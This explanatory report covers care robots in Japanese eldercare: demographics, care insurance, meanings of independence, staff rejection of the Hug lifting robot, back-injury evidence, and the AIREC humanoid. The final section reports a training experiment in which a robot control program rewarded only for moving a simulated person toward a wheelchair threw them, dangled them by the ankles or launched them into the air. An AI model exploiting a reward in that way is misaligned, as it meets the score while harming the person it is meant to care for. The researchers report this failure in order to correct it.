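# Robots and AI in eldercare: claims of independence and what field studies in Japan found

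## Japanese eldercare, care robots and three meanings of independence

In Japanese policy, a "care robot" (*kaigo robotto*) is a sensing or powered device used in the care of older people. The term is broader than the English word "robot" suggests, covering both humanoids that lead exercises and pads under mattresses that detect when a sleeper gets up. Since the 2000s, Japanese governments and manufacturers have promoted these devices by promising that frail older people will live more independently and caregivers will have lighter work. Japan has the highest share of older people among the larger countries and has spent public money on care machines for well over a decade, so there is now a fair amount of evidence on what happens when they are used.

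About 36.24 million people in Japan were 65 or older on 15 September 2026, a record 29.6 percent of the population, according to government estimates reported in Xinhua's *Proportion of people aged 65 or older in Japan hits record high* (2026). Of these, 21.68 million were 75 or older. The older population grew by only about 20,000 in a year, so its share is rising mostly because the rest of the population is shrinking. Growth will pick up again as a large generation born in the early 1970s reaches old age. The Straits Times' *Japan’s elderly population makes up record 29%, highest among other nations* (2026) gives a projection of 39.45 million, or 36.3 percent, for 2045. The working-age population, meanwhile, is shrinking. *高齢化の状況* (2026), part of the Cabinet Office's yearly white paper on ageing, puts the number of people aged 15 to 64 at 73.53 million in October 2025, and the official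 projection for 2040 is 62.13 million.

### Long-term care insurance and care levels

Before 2000, Japanese municipalities assigned care services to older people, who had no choice of provider. Many stayed in hospital for long periods with little medical reason, because the state had made medical treatment almost free for people over 70 in the early 1970s. *Ageing in Japan* (Brucksch and Schultz, 2018), an interview study from the German Institute for Japanese Studies, describes this history up to the long-term care insurance (*kaigo hoken*), which parliament enacted in 1997 and which began in 2000.

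Everyone who lives in Japan must join the long-term care insurance system at 40, according to Shizuoka Prefecture's *介護保険制度概要*, an outline of the system with an English text. Premiums supply half of the money and taxes the other half. According to the funding chart of the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, the state contributes 25 percent of the total, and prefectures and municipalities contribute 12.5 percent each, though prefectures contribute somewhat more for institutional care. Users pay between 10 and 30 percent of the cost of their care, depending on income, according to the *Long-Term Care Insurance Burden Ratio Certificate* from Inagi City, a Tokyo suburb.

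To get services, a person applies to the municipality for an assessment. An assessor goes through 74 items about the applicant's daily life, and the applicant's doctor adds an opinion (Japan Health Policy NOW, *Japan’s Long-Term Care Insurance System*). The municipality then assigns one of seven grades. Support levels 1 and 2 are for people who need some help to keep their health and abilities. Care levels 1 to 5 are for people who need regular care, with level 5 for those who need the most. A care manager helps the person choose services. The person is reassessed every two years, or sooner if their health gets markedly worse.

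The insurance pays according to care level, so a care home earns a higher basic fee for a resident at level 5 than for one at level 3. If a device helped a resident regain abilities and drop a level, the home's basic income for that resident would fall, although separate bonuses for rehabilitation make up part of the difference.

At the end of May 2026, 7.394 million people held a certificate at one of the seven levels, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's monthly statistical summary, *介護保険事業状況報告の概要* (2026). They included about a fifth of all insured people aged 65 or older. Most live outside institutions. In-home services, a category that includes day centres, had 4.475 million users, while facilities had 975,000. Facilities nevertheless accounted for 291 billion of the 969 billion yen the insurance paid out in that month's accounts.

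### The public care home and its staff

More than half of those facility residents, 584,000 people, live in special nursing homes (*tokubetsu yōgo rōjin hōmu*). Public insurance pays most of the bill, and non-profit social welfare corporations run most of the homes. Since 2015 the homes have admitted only people at care level 3 or above, with some exceptions. Many residents have dementia, and many stay until they die. Another 342,000 people are in health facilities for older people, which offer nursing and rehabilitation between hospital and home.

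Care workers (*kaigo shokuin*) get residents out of bed, wash and dress them, take them to the toilet, help them eat, and keep records of this work. Some hold a national qualification. Nurses and care managers work alongside them. The government has tried to expand the workforce with foreign workers and with assistants who take over simpler tasks. Much of the physical work is transfer, which means moving a person between bed, wheelchair, toilet and bath.

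Special nursing homes have an average of 2.0 residents per worker, according to *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a set of slides on care-technology policy from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Homes need staff for all 168 hours of the week, and a worker on a forty-hour week covers less than a quarter of them. A ratio of 2.0 therefore means roughly eight residents for every worker on duty, averaged over day and night and before allowing for holidays, with more residents per worker at night.

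The same slides contain the official staffing projection. Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022. The ministry estimates that it will need about 2.40 million in fiscal 2026 and about 2.72 million in fiscal 2040, some 570,000 more than in 2022. That figure is the difference between a past headcount and a future need, though officials sometimes call it a shortage. Municipalities estimate how much care they will have to provide, prefectures convert the estimates into workers, and the ministry adds up the results. The calculation does not forecast how many people will actually be working in care in 2040. The estimates also change from one round to the next. According to Brucksch and Schultz, the ministry expected in 2015 that Japan would need 2.53 million care workers in 2025, which is more than it now expects for 2026.

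Better pay and working conditions could close part of the gap, and the ministry lists measures on both. It also aims to cut working time by 20 percent by 2040, with technology as one of the main means. If that cut reduced staffing needs by the same proportion, the care system would need about 2.18 million workers in 2040 instead of 2.72 million, which is close to the size of the 2022 workforce.

### The promise, from Innovation 25 to Society 5.0

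The hope that machines will make up for a shortage of workers goes back to Japanese factories. *Feeling Machines*, by the anthropologist Shawn Bender, recounts how industry automated after the 1973 oil shock and many Japanese came to think of their country as a "robot kingdom". Around 2000, engineers began to adapt factory technology to the care of older and disabled people.

Shinzō Abe's first cabinet took up the idea in 2007, when it adopted Innovation 25, a long-term plan for the Japan of 2025. The planners illustrated it with a day in the life of a fictional family that had a household robot. A national Robot Care Project followed in 2013. In 2016, the government's Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan introduced the term Society 5.0 for a society in which sensors, data and AI connect with physical services.

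Bender's fieldwork, which began in 2010, falls between the two plans. He rented a room in Tokyo from a couple in their seventies. The husband, Minoru Murata, had lost much of the use of his right side after an aneurysm. When Bender described a powered walking suit he had recently seen at its maker's showroom, Murata wanted to know when he could get one, but the maker leased the suit to institutions and did not sell it to individuals. Bender met many roboticists who were proud of short field studies but expected real use and demand to come later, when Japan had even more old people. The year that Innovation 25 described, 2025, has now passed.

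Japanese officials have explicitly tied devices to independence. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's definition of assistive equipment includes equipment "to assist independence in activities of daily living", in the official translation that Brucksch and Schultz quote. The Japanese phrase for this aim is *jiritsu shien*, support for independence. It appears in the ministry's slides on productivity in care, *テクノロジー等を活用した介護現場における生産性向上の重要性とその施策について* (2026), alongside the broader goal that older people should be able to live their daily lives independently, as far as possible, in the area they know.

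In those slides, the ministry also defines productivity as using technology to lighten the work and having staff spend the time they save on direct care. This is in tension with another aim that Brucksch and Schultz found in government policy, which was to reduce the number of staff that care requires. A home can use a saved hour to give residents more care or to cut staff hours, but not both. Much of the disagreement over care robots is about which of these happens.

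### What officially counts as a care robot

The Health Ministry calls a device a care robot if it uses robot technology and supports users' independence or reduces carers' workload. Robot technology here means a system that senses, processes the information and acts on it. In practice, a priority list matters more than this definition because it influences where development money and subsidies go. The trade ministry leads development, and the Health Ministry leads trials in care homes.

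The current list, in force since April 2025, has nine fields and sixteen items. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), a survey report on care technology, includes a chart of it. Many descriptions still give the older list of six fields and thirteen items, which lacked the last three rows below.

| Field | Items | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Wearable; non-wearable | Adds power to the carer's body, or helps the carer to move a person |
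| Mobility | Outdoor; indoor; wearable | Helps an older person to walk, stand up, sit down or reach the toilet |
| Toileting | Waste disposal; prediction and detection; help with movements | Toilets with an adjustable position, sensors for timing, help with clothing |
| Monitoring and communication | Monitoring in facilities; monitoring at home; communication | Sensor systems with an outside connection; devices that support communication |
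| Bathing | One item | Helps with the care and movements of bathing |
| Care-work support | One item | Collects and stores care information for use in services |
| Functional training (new) | One item | Helps staff to assess, plan and carry out training |
| Meals and nutrition (new) | One item | Helps with the tasks around meals and nutrition |
| Dementia support (new) | One item | Supports independent daily life or individual care for people with cognitive decline |

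The list's official name used to refer to robot technology. It now refers to care technology, which is reasonable because record-keeping software can be included.

The ministry defines both transfer items by what they do for the carer. Mobility devices help the older person directly. Software for records helps staff, and any benefit to residents depends on how staff use the time it saves. The word for independence appears only once in these one-line definitions, in the new dementia field. A lifting machine may still help someone to stand, but it does not have to do so to be on the list.

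### Three meanings of independence

When spoken, *jiritsu* can mean either standing on one's own feet or governing oneself, but the two meanings are written differently. Policy documents on care use the spelling that means standing on one's own feet. The English word "independence" is also ambiguous, with at least three meanings.

Functional independence is the ability to do everyday tasks, such as standing up or using the toilet, without another person's help. Researchers measure it with scales of daily activities. One of the most common, the Barthel Index, scores people on ten activities, including feeding, dressing and climbing stairs, for a maximum of 100 points.

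Independent living at home means staying in one's own home instead of moving to an institution, and is usually measured by the time until that move. In a 2012 government survey that Brucksch and Schultz cite, most Japanese people over 55 wanted to remain at home until the end of their lives. In 2014, 12.8 percent of deaths occurred at home and 75.2 percent in hospital.

Control over one's care means deciding who helps, when and how, even when one cannot do without the help. A paralysed woman who tells her assistant when to get her up and what to cook has little functional independence but a great deal of control. A care home resident who can walk well but is not allowed to leave the building has more functional independence but little control. Few trials measure control, which is the hardest of the three kinds of independence to quantify.

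A single device can increase one kind of independence and reduce another. Through the insurance, people can rent a sensor that sends a message when someone with dementia goes outside. Suppose a daughter has been afraid to leave her father alone, but the sensor makes her feel able to go back to work, and he stays in his own home for another year as a result. He is more independent in the sense of living at home, but he has less control over his day because he can no longer take a walk without someone being alerted and perhaps coming to fetch him back. His functional independence is unchanged, because he walks as well as before. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise that the sensor supports independence even if the father had good reason to complain that it had taken his away.

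Official surveys do not make these distinctions. When the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare asked providers why they had bought a device, one possible answer was "quality of care". The explanation beside it combined support for users' independence, more chances for social contact, and evidence-based care, so a manager who ticked that box might have had any of these in mind.

### Measuring quality of life

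A person can become more independent without a better quality of life, or the reverse, so researchers measure quality of life separately. Japanese care homes that claim an extra insurance payment for using technology must report once a year on changes in their residents' quality of life, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare names the WHO-5 as the measure. This World Health Organization questionnaire has five statements about the past two weeks: the person felt cheerful, felt calm, felt active, woke up rested, and had a daily life full of interesting things. The person rates each statement from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Multiplying the sum by four gives a score between 0 and 100.

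The WHO-5 is short and easy to compare, which explains its appeal to an administration. It measures mood and energy but not privacy, dignity or having a say, so a resident could lose much of her control over her care without her score changing.

Dementia makes the measurement much harder. To answer the questions, a person has to look back over two weeks, form a general judgement and fit it to a six-point scale. People with mild dementia can often answer simple questions about how they are, though not always consistently from one day to the next. People with severe dementia often cannot answer. Researchers then ask a relative or care worker, who tends to give lower ratings than the person would, perhaps because they judge by what the person has lost. Studies of care robots have a further problem, because the care worker who fills in the form has usually seen the robot arrive and may have views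 about it.

The alternative is for observers with a checklist to count smiles, words, restless movements or minutes of attention, which requires no answers from the person. These counts cover only behaviour during the period of observation. If a resident laughs at a robot for ten minutes, she enjoyed those ten minutes, but this does not show that her life is better. Changes in agitation are also ambiguous. A drop may mean contentment or only tiredness, and some of what staff record as agitation is a resident's way of refusing something.

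### What ethnographers and trials can find out

A randomised trial assigns people or care homes by chance to a device or to a comparison. With enough people or homes, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference can be attributed to the device. No other method is as good at ruling out other explanations. For example, homes that buy robots may have keener managers or more money than homes that do not, and people having a bad month often improve without a device.

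The number of participants can make a trial seem more informative than it is. Researchers often randomise whole care homes because residents of one home share staff and a sitting room. Those residents also tend to resemble one another. If each home contributes *m* residents and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the effective sample size is the total number of residents divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten homes of twenty residents and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, so the 200 residents provide about as much information as 103 unrelated people would.

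The more serious limits of a trial are what it measures and for how long. Researchers choose a few outcomes in advance and track them for some weeks or months. This guards against picking out a lucky result afterwards, but it also means that unexpected effects go unmeasured. A few weeks is long enough for people to enjoy a new machine, but too short for them to get bored with it or for staff to work out what they want to do with it.

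Official time studies are even narrower. They typically compare the minutes staff spend on each task before and after a device arrives, usually without a randomised comparison group. For instance, the ministry reports that sensors that predict when a resident will need the toilet reduced the number of trips on which nothing happened and saved each worker about three minutes per shift. These figures don't show whether, when a resident asks to go at another time, staff now take them at once or tell them that the sensor shows no need.

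An ethnographer could find that out by spending a long time in a place, watching, joining in and interviewing to learn what people do and what it means to them. This method is most useful when people will not or cannot say what they feel. In *Care, Ethics, and Omoiyari*, Coates (2025) recommends *omoiyari*, an empathy based on close attention, and reads people's feelings more from observation than from direct questions. Her fieldwork was with elderly film fans in western Japan and did not involve robots, but her approach also applies to a resident who has lost most of her speech, because a researcher has little besides observation to rely on. A researcher who stays a long time also sees work that no form records, such as fetching, charging and cleaning a machine and coaxing a reluctant resident to use it.

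Ethnographers can observe only a few places. The anthropologist James Wright did seven months of fieldwork in one Japanese care home, which he gave the pseudonym Sakura. That is long enough to see a routine form and break down, but one home is not enough to establish how common its experience is, and he had no similar home without robots for comparison. Ethnographic books also take years to produce. Bender began fieldwork in 2010, and a complaint about the clumsy speech of a 2010s robot may not apply to a talking device of 2026. Complaints about storage space, or about who has time to switch a robot on, probably stay relevant longer.

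Ethnographic findings also depend on the observer, who decides which scenes go into the book and what they mean, usually without a second person to check. Coates quotes the anthropologist Elise Edwards as saying that ethnographers are "still the ones in control of the actual act of writing our texts". Someone who comes to a care home convinced that care is a human relationship will notice the moments when a machine gets in the way of that relationship. A careful writer also reports moments when the machine helps or makes no difference, and readers can look for them.

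Trials and on-site observation are most useful when they study the same device. If a trial finds no benefit, the device may be useless, or staff may have stopped using it after the second week. The outcome scores look the same in both cases, so researchers need an observer on site, or at least a log of use, to tell which happened.

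## The Hug lifting robot in a Japanese care home

Staff at Sakura, the Japanese care home where James Wright did his fieldwork, turned down a lifting robot called Hug, even though most of them had back pain. Lifting and moving residents looks like the physical care task best suited to a machine, because staff do it many times a day and it hurts their backs. Japan's government and manufacturers have invested heavily in lifting robots, assuming care workers would welcome them.

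### Wright's fieldwork at Sakura

Wright spent three months among engineers at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, the public institute that ran the national Robot Care Project. He then spent seven months at Sakura, a special nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture, next to Tokyo. He observed how staff gave care before the robots arrived, during trials of Hug, Paro (a robotic seal) and Pepper (a humanoid robot), and after the robots were gone. Hug's maker, the Fuji Corporation, lent the home a trial model. Each trial lasted six weeks, according to a review of Wright's book, *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), by Anne Allison of Duke University. The book's title is a reply to two Japanese books with the opposite claim.

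Wright counted 37 care staff for 80 residents at Sakura. About half the staff were permanent, and the other half were temporary or part-time. The mean age was 44 for staff and 89 for residents. The residents' mean care level was 3.9. Almost all of them had some dementia or a significant physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs.

Robert Marshall notes in his review of Wright's book (2023) that a resident who cannot get up alone needs about eight lifts a day to get out of bed, on and off the toilet, into the bath and back to bed. Allison gives a total of about 400 lifts a day, which would mean that staff lifted about fifty of the eighty residents.

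More than 80 percent of the care workers reported back pain (86 percent, according to Marshall). Allison writes that lifting had caused back problems in 58 percent, so the two reviewers may be citing answers to different questions. Both figures are high. *Effects of an online organizational intervention targeting managers in nursing homes* (Tani and Ebara, 2026) reports that in most occupations about a quarter of workers have low back pain, and that Japanese health care workers, nursing home staff in particular, get work-related back pain at about 2.5 times the average rate for all industries.

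### A transfer by hand and a transfer with Hug

To move a resident from bed to wheelchair by hand, a carer puts the wheelchair beside the bed, helps the resident sit on the edge of the bed and sets her feet on the floor. The carer then bends, puts both arms around her and pulls her forward until her weight is off the mattress. They turn together, and the carer lowers her into the chair. If she is heavy or cannot support herself, a second carer helps. This usually takes less than a minute.

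Hug imitates this embrace. It is a battery-powered stand with a plate for the feet, a pad for the knees, a larger pad for the chest and stomach, and two soft arms. *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022), a study in three Japanese care homes, describes how it works:

1. The carer sits the resident on the edge of the bed, puts her feet on the plate and brings the machine up until its pad touches her knees.
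2. The carer lowers the chest pad until it lightly touches her thighs, slides the arms under her armpits and asks her to hold the handles.
3. The carer presses "Stand up". The machine first moves her chest forward instead of upward, so that her body tips over her knees and her buttocks leave the bed.
4. The arms rotate and the shaft rises until she is standing against the pad.
5. The carer moves the machine, with the resident on it, to the wheelchair and presses "Sit down", which reverses the movement.

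To use Hug, a resident must be able to stay sitting. She does not have to sit up from lying down by herself, which three of the ten residents in the study could not do. A resident with some dementia can use it if she can follow the instruction to hold on. Hug is unsuitable for someone who is completely bedridden and unnecessary for someone who can stand steadily. While it holds a resident upright, a carer can change her underwear or a pad, which is otherwise difficult. Staff can take her a short way on it to a toilet in her own room, but under the manual they must not use it for longer trips along a corridor.

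Because Hug has no sling, residents put weight on their own legs. The researchers expect this to preserve some strength, though they did not measure it. A carer still has to position the resident and press the buttons, so Hug does not give her functional independence. The same study mentions another Japanese device, Ai-Ijo-kun, which comes closer because people can use a remote control to move themselves from bed to wheelchair.

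### Why the staff refused it

In *Relatives and Robots*, Wright told the anthropologist Jason Danely that the care workers rejected Hug "perhaps more than any of the other robots". They said they wanted to care with their own hands. One thought it disrespectful to move an older person around "like a piece of luggage".

Carers at Sakura talked and joked with residents while lifting them by hand, and Wright connects this with *anshin*, or peace of mind, which good care was supposed to give to both. Touch probably helps, because a resident who feels familiar arms around her has some assurance that she will not fall, and a carer who feels her stiffen or sag can respond at once. Carers also used the word *yorisou*, which Danely translates as "snuggling up", and spoke of reducing the distance between themselves and the residents, whereas Hug put a machine between them.

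Some care workers objected partly because they felt that the robot lessened the dignity of their work and their pride in it, according to Wright's account, which Hundt (2024) quotes in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*. The job is badly paid, and skill with people is a large part of what makes it more than moving bodies.

Hug also drew practical complaints. Somebody has to move the robot into place before it can lift anyone, and the model used in the three-home study weighed 60 kilograms, although a later one weighs 35. Hundt describes how the machine could block a room or corridor so that staff and residents couldn't get past. Carers also had to clean, store and maintain it.

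Sakura's staff were open to other technology. They kept their records on iPads, and the home eventually adopted robotic vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to clean the floors. But the staff regarded lifting, unlike cleaning, as part of care.

Even so, it is hard to tell how much of the refusal came from principle and how much from lack of practice. In *Investigating proficiency*, carers new to Hug used it for only 13 of a resident's 74 transfers in the second week, and for fewer than half in the fifth. Six of those first 13 took more than one carer, so the machine briefly made the work heavier. The researchers concluded that a home needs at least six weeks before Hug becomes effective, the length of the whole trial at Sakura. Wright therefore saw how staff reacted to an unfamiliar machine, and it is unknown whether they would have felt the same after a year.

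*Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* (2021) describes similar reluctance at four facilities that Vogt and König toured in 2019. Managers hoped that robotic devices would reduce back strain and make it easier to recruit and keep staff, but staff were slow to accept them, and the devices that came into use often needed extra adjustment by hand. A researcher on Japanese care robots, writing in Asia Times (2026), still sees a big gap between staged demonstrations and everyday reality.

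### What the extra minutes cost

The complaint about time is the easiest to check. In a hypothetical home where 40 residents each need eight lifts a day, a machine that adds one minute to each lift would take up 320 more minutes of staff time, or more than five hours, every day.

The three-home study provides measured times to replace the assumed minute. Observers followed carers through a day shift and timed what they did. The table compares their results with one minute for a transfer by hand, which slightly favours the machines. The figure for a sling hoist, which lifts the person in a fabric seat, comes from earlier research cited in the study.

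| Method | Minutes per transfer | Extra staff time for 320 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, one carer | Under 1 | None |
| Hug, second week | 4.6 | 19 hours a day |
| Hug, fifth week | 3.0 | 11 hours a day |
| Hug after more than two years, including fetching and putting away | 2.4 | 7.5 hours a day |
| Sling hoist | 5.5 | 24 hours a day |

The figures for new users come from only seven and eight timed transfers, which varied widely. Those users also had a machine reserved for each resident, so they spent little time fetching it. At the experienced home, where the machine was kept in a corridor, the transfer itself took 1.5 minutes, and fetching and returning the machine took up most of the remaining time.

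For a home like Sakura, 7.5 hours would be a noticeable but not enormous loss of time. If all 37 of its care workers had been full-time, they would have worked about 210 hours a day in total, so the loss would be at least 3.5 percent. The problem is that the time would be needed in busy periods, when most residents have to get up or go to the table at about the same hour. Carers at the experienced home said that one Hug could serve only three or four people in these periods, so forty residents would require ten machines or more, and space to store them.

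When a transfer by hand takes two carers a minute each, it uses two minutes of staff time, and one experienced carer with Hug uses only about 24 seconds more. She also doesn't have to find a colleague and wait for her. A home might lose no time if it used Hug only for its heaviest transfers, but it would lose a great deal if it tried to use Hug for everybody. However, many residents who need two carers cannot sit up well enough for Hug.

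### Did residents object too?

The care workers who called Hug disrespectful were speaking on behalf of the residents. Allison reports that some residents at Sakura did not mind the robots or welcomed them, and that the objections came from the staff, but she is referring to all three robots, especially Paro. Hundt criticises Wright's book for describing how residents behaved without examining their own point of view, and the book does offer little evidence of how it felt to be lifted by Hug.

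The three-home study does not fill the gap, because its questionnaire about Hug's effects went only to carers. In the two homes that were new to Hug, four of the six residents approached agreed to take part, so some people preferred to do without it. At the home that already had experience with Hug, seven of the eight carers agreed "somewhat" that they communicated more with residents when using it, while at one of the new homes only one carer thought so after six weeks. In earlier research, the same group had counted 2.4 times as many spoken exchanges in transfers with Hug as in transfers by hand. That seems to contradict Wright, but transfers with Hug take longer, and the count did not separate jokes from reminders to hold the handles.

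More is known about hoists. *The Interactive Enactment of Care Technologies* (Hornecker, Bischof and colleagues, 2020) describes a German care home where staff used a sling hoist every day. One of the researchers worked there for two months as an intern. A person in the hoist looked to the researchers like a package on a crane, similar to what the carer at Sakura said about luggage. The researchers then asked two carers to lift them in it too.

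The German carers still touched residents and joked with them. They announced each lift in the same drawn-out tone, saying "Sooo", then the resident's name, then that she was going up. One of their jokes was that "only flying is better". They guided residents' feet to keep their legs from catching, and held frightened residents by the hand. Two or sometimes three trained carers, often with an intern, looked after 18 to 22 residents, so they were hardly less busy than their Japanese counterparts. Evidently a machine can do the lifting without ending the kind of contact that Sakura's staff valued, at least once carers know the machine well enough to pay attention to the person.

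Residents' reactions depended a good deal on their state of mind. One woman, who had lost the use of much of her body in a stroke but whose mind was clear, knew the procedure and shifted her weight to help. Staff asked her every day whether she wanted to get into her electric wheelchair or stay in bed. The hoist helped make this a real choice and so gave her some control over her care, though no functional independence. Some residents with advanced dementia were confused and afraid on bad days, especially as they left the mattress. One woman often screamed and cried. Carers could sometimes calm her by explaining every step in advance, but only on days when she was responsive.

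The design of the hoist contributes to this fear. Kurata, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device introducing direct touch* that the straps of an ordinary sling hoist meet at a single point, so the person can sway or turn and may have too little support for the trunk and neck. Hug avoids the swaying because the resident's feet stay on a plate, but it does not support her from behind. Kurata and colleagues built a prototype that addresses the Sakura objection more directly. Two cables carry the weight while the carer keeps one arm behind the person's shoulders and the other behind the knees, and the motors respond to the carer's movements. Four physiotherapists and eight people without experience tested it by lifting a 43-kilogram dummy. On a five-point scale, the physiotherapists rated the direct touch 4.8 on average and the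 others 4.3. Because they lifted a dummy, the test did not show how the device feels to the person in the sling.

### Back injuries and no-lifting rules

Lifting residents by hand injures many carers, even if they and the residents value it. In *Caregiving activities causing occupational low back pain in Japanese social welfare facilities*, Iwakiri, Miki and Sasaki (2026) examined employers' accident reports for 2018 and 2019. They found 2,722 back injuries that had kept staff of welfare facilities and hospitals off work for at least four days. The average absence was 25 days. Just over half of the injuries, 1,413, happened during transfers. In welfare facilities, a third of the transfer injuries with a known route happened while moving someone from bed to wheelchair, and another quarter from wheelchair to bed. Most of the injured staff had been working alone.

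Only six people hurt themselves while using a transfer aid: one with a lift, two with a sliding sheet and three with a sliding board. The reports do not show how often staff used aids, so this low count does not prove that aids are safe. Six is 0.4 percent of the number of injuries during transfers. If staff used aids for more than 0.4 percent of transfers, which seems likely even in Japan, the risk was lower with an aid than without one.

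Other countries acted on this risk long ago. British regulations from 1992 require employers to avoid or reduce manual lifting that could cause injury, and the Royal College of Nursing concluded that "no-one should routinely manually lift patients". An Australian nurses' union adopted a similar policy in the 1990s, and the United States has guidelines for nursing homes. Under such rules, carers ordinarily use a hoist to move a person who cannot stand, and lifting her by hand may break the home's safety rules. The feeling at Sakura that lifting by hand is respectful in a way that using a machine is not therefore depends partly on what carers there had learned to regard as good practice.

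The evidence that hoists protect staff is encouraging but not very rigorous. The literature review *Interventions to reduce work-related musculoskeletal disorders among healthcare staff in nursing homes* includes an American programme in which homes bought hoists, trained their workers and set up procedures for use and maintenance. Among 11,603 staff, compensation claims fell by 11 percent in the first year and 14 percent in the second. In another American study, of 1,154 staff, the share with low back pain had declined to 37 percent after two years and 22 percent after six. Neither study assigned homes to hoists at random. People with bad backs are also more likely to leave the job over six years, which makes those who remain look healthier. Homes introduced training and new rules along with the hoists, so the hoists may not account for all of the improvement.

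The Japan No-Lift Association has promoted Australia's no-lifting approach since 2009. Under the Health Ministry's 2013 back pain guidelines for employers, staff should not, as a rule, lift people by strength alone. But these are only guidelines, and many homes have kept lifting by hand. In a 2014 survey cited in *Investigating proficiency*, 14.7 percent of care facilities had a floor or ceiling lift, and only a fifth of those used it daily. The researchers also list as obstacles cost, complicated subsidy applications and how little Japanese care schools teach about such equipment.

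Advice to managers has not achieved much either. Tani and Ebara randomly assigned 50 nursing homes in Fukuoka Prefecture to seven online sessions on preventing back pain or to a control group that received links to the ministry's general advice. After six months, carers' pain differed between the groups by 0.08 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.55 to 0.40, so a benefit of even one point is unlikely. Only six managers attended all the sessions. The trial did not test lifting devices, but it suggests that emailing a toolkit to Japanese homes will not change their practice. Tani and Ebara report that, in earlier research, lifting devices could reduce injuries but were not enough where heavy workloads and time pressure persisted.

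Dutch workplace guidelines require staff to use lifting equipment, but a study there found that they did not use a lift in 28 percent of the nursing home transfers that called for one, and in 57 percent of such transfers in hospitals. The usual explanation was that the lift was not near the bed. Sakura's staff had similarly complained about having to fetch Hug.

### Homes where lifting machines stayed in use

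The experienced home in the three-home study had used Hug daily for more than two years. Its carers used it for 97 percent of transfers of the residents chosen for it, almost always working alone. All eight carers who answered the questionnaire said that it reduced physical strain. Each of the two units studied had 18 places and one Hug, which served mainly three residents. New staff trained for at least two weeks before using it, whereas at the newly equipped homes the manufacturer had started by giving the manager and a few carers an hour's instruction.

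The researchers chose this home because it was already known for using Hug regularly, so it shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. Wright interviewed managers and staff at several other Japanese homes that had bought care robots, and people from robot companies, and found that the homes had largely stopped using the robots within a few months. Lifting machines may well stay in use where a home picks a few suitable residents, keeps the machine close to them and gives staff time to practise.

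Panasonic's Resyone doesn't have to be fetched, because it is also the resident's bed. Half of the mattress separates and folds into a wheelchair. The carer moves the resident onto that half, then presses buttons to detach it, raise the back and form the seat. Nobody has to lift the resident, who doesn't need to be able to sit up beforehand.

*Reduction of multiple-caregiver assistance* (2022) followed one Resyone in a special nursing home for eleven months. Its user was a tall man in his early eighties with severe disabilities and dementia. Before it arrived, about 60 percent of his transfers took two carers. The share fell to 22 percent after three weeks, and after eleven months a single carer did every transfer. Of the 17 carers involved, 13 answered the final questionnaire, and 62 percent of those agreed at least somewhat that they could give effective help with it. Carers complained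 that the chair weighed about 50 kilograms, could not cross a 5-millimetre step and let the man slide forward in his seat. Shifting him to one side of the bed was still hard work.

The study covered one man in one home, with no comparison group. The carers said they could now get him up when he was ready instead of at a set time when two of them were free, and transfer times do not measure this benefit. His functional independence had not changed, but he may have gained some control over his day. The researchers interviewed carers and managers about this, but not him.

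## The AIREC humanoid: lifting a mannequin in the laboratory

In November 2026, engineers in Edinburgh and Tokyo reported that a humanoid robot called AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care) had lifted a medical mannequin out of bed and put it in a wheelchair without human help. They want AIREC to do the whole transfer alone, whereas Hug and Resyone still need a carer to position the resident and press the buttons.

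*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers trained AIREC to lift a mannequin. They know of no earlier humanoid that had completed this transfer without a caregiver's help. But the mannequin weighed only 15 kilograms, and the robot was repeating a movement that a program had computed beforehand in simulation.

Moonshot, a Japanese government research programme with goals for 2050, funded the project. A team at Waseda University in Tokyo joined the programme in 2020, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026), and the project aims to build a robot that can change nappies by 2030.

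### Learning to lift by trial and error

AIREC has a head, a torso, two arms and two hands, on a base that can roll in any direction. Its control program learned by trial and error in a simulated bedroom, using a method called reinforcement learning. The program received the positions of the robot and the person, moved the robot's joints slightly and got a score, called a reward. Over many attempts, it learned to produce movements that scored higher. One consumer graphics card ran 2,048 copies of the bedroom at once, so the program performed well after about an hour.

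Lifting a person is hard to learn this way. The robot has 35 separately controlled movements and the simulated person has 15 joints, so the number of possible combinations is enormous. Most random movements close to a bed and a body end in a collision.

For comparison, the researchers trained a version whose reward for carrying depended only on bringing the simulated person closer to the wheelchair, regardless of how it moved them. When the wheelchair was near the bed, this version typically threw the person, dropped them into its other hand, or lifted them by the head or a single thigh. The researchers also trained it five times with the wheelchair further away and an obstacle in between. One of the resulting programs carried the person upside down by the ankles, two launched them into the air, one flipped them through a full circle, and one succeeded.

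Miller and colleagues then added three kinds of guidance. They marked eight points on the robot and five on the person (the shoulders, thighs and waist) and paired them up. For example, they paired the robot's hands with the person's left shoulder and left thigh, and parts of its arms with the right shoulder and right thigh. The program receives the distance *d* between the points of each pair and earns a reward of 1 − tanh(*d*/*k*), which rises towards 1 as the points approach each other. The researchers set *k* so that this reward is 0.05 at the starting distance and about 0.28 at half that distance. With these rewards, the program learns to put both arms around the body instead of grabbing it with one hand.

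A separate reward for carrying depends on the robot keeping hold of the person. The program multiplies this reward by 1/(1 + e^((*d* − 0.3)/*k*)), where *d* is now the largest distance in metres between the robot's hands or forearms and their partner points, and *k* sets how sharply the multiplier changes with distance. The reward is halved at 30 centimetres and drops to almost nothing if the person flies out of the robot's arms. Because the formula uses only distance, it does not check whether the robot is touching the person.

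The last addition is a suggested path. With a reward based only on distance to the chair, the program moves the person in a straight line, even if something is in the way. The researchers drew a curve of 100 waypoints from the bed to the chair. The person's five points have to pass within 25 centimetres of each waypoint, in order. Early in training, the program followed the whole curve, but later it left the curve where another movement worked better.

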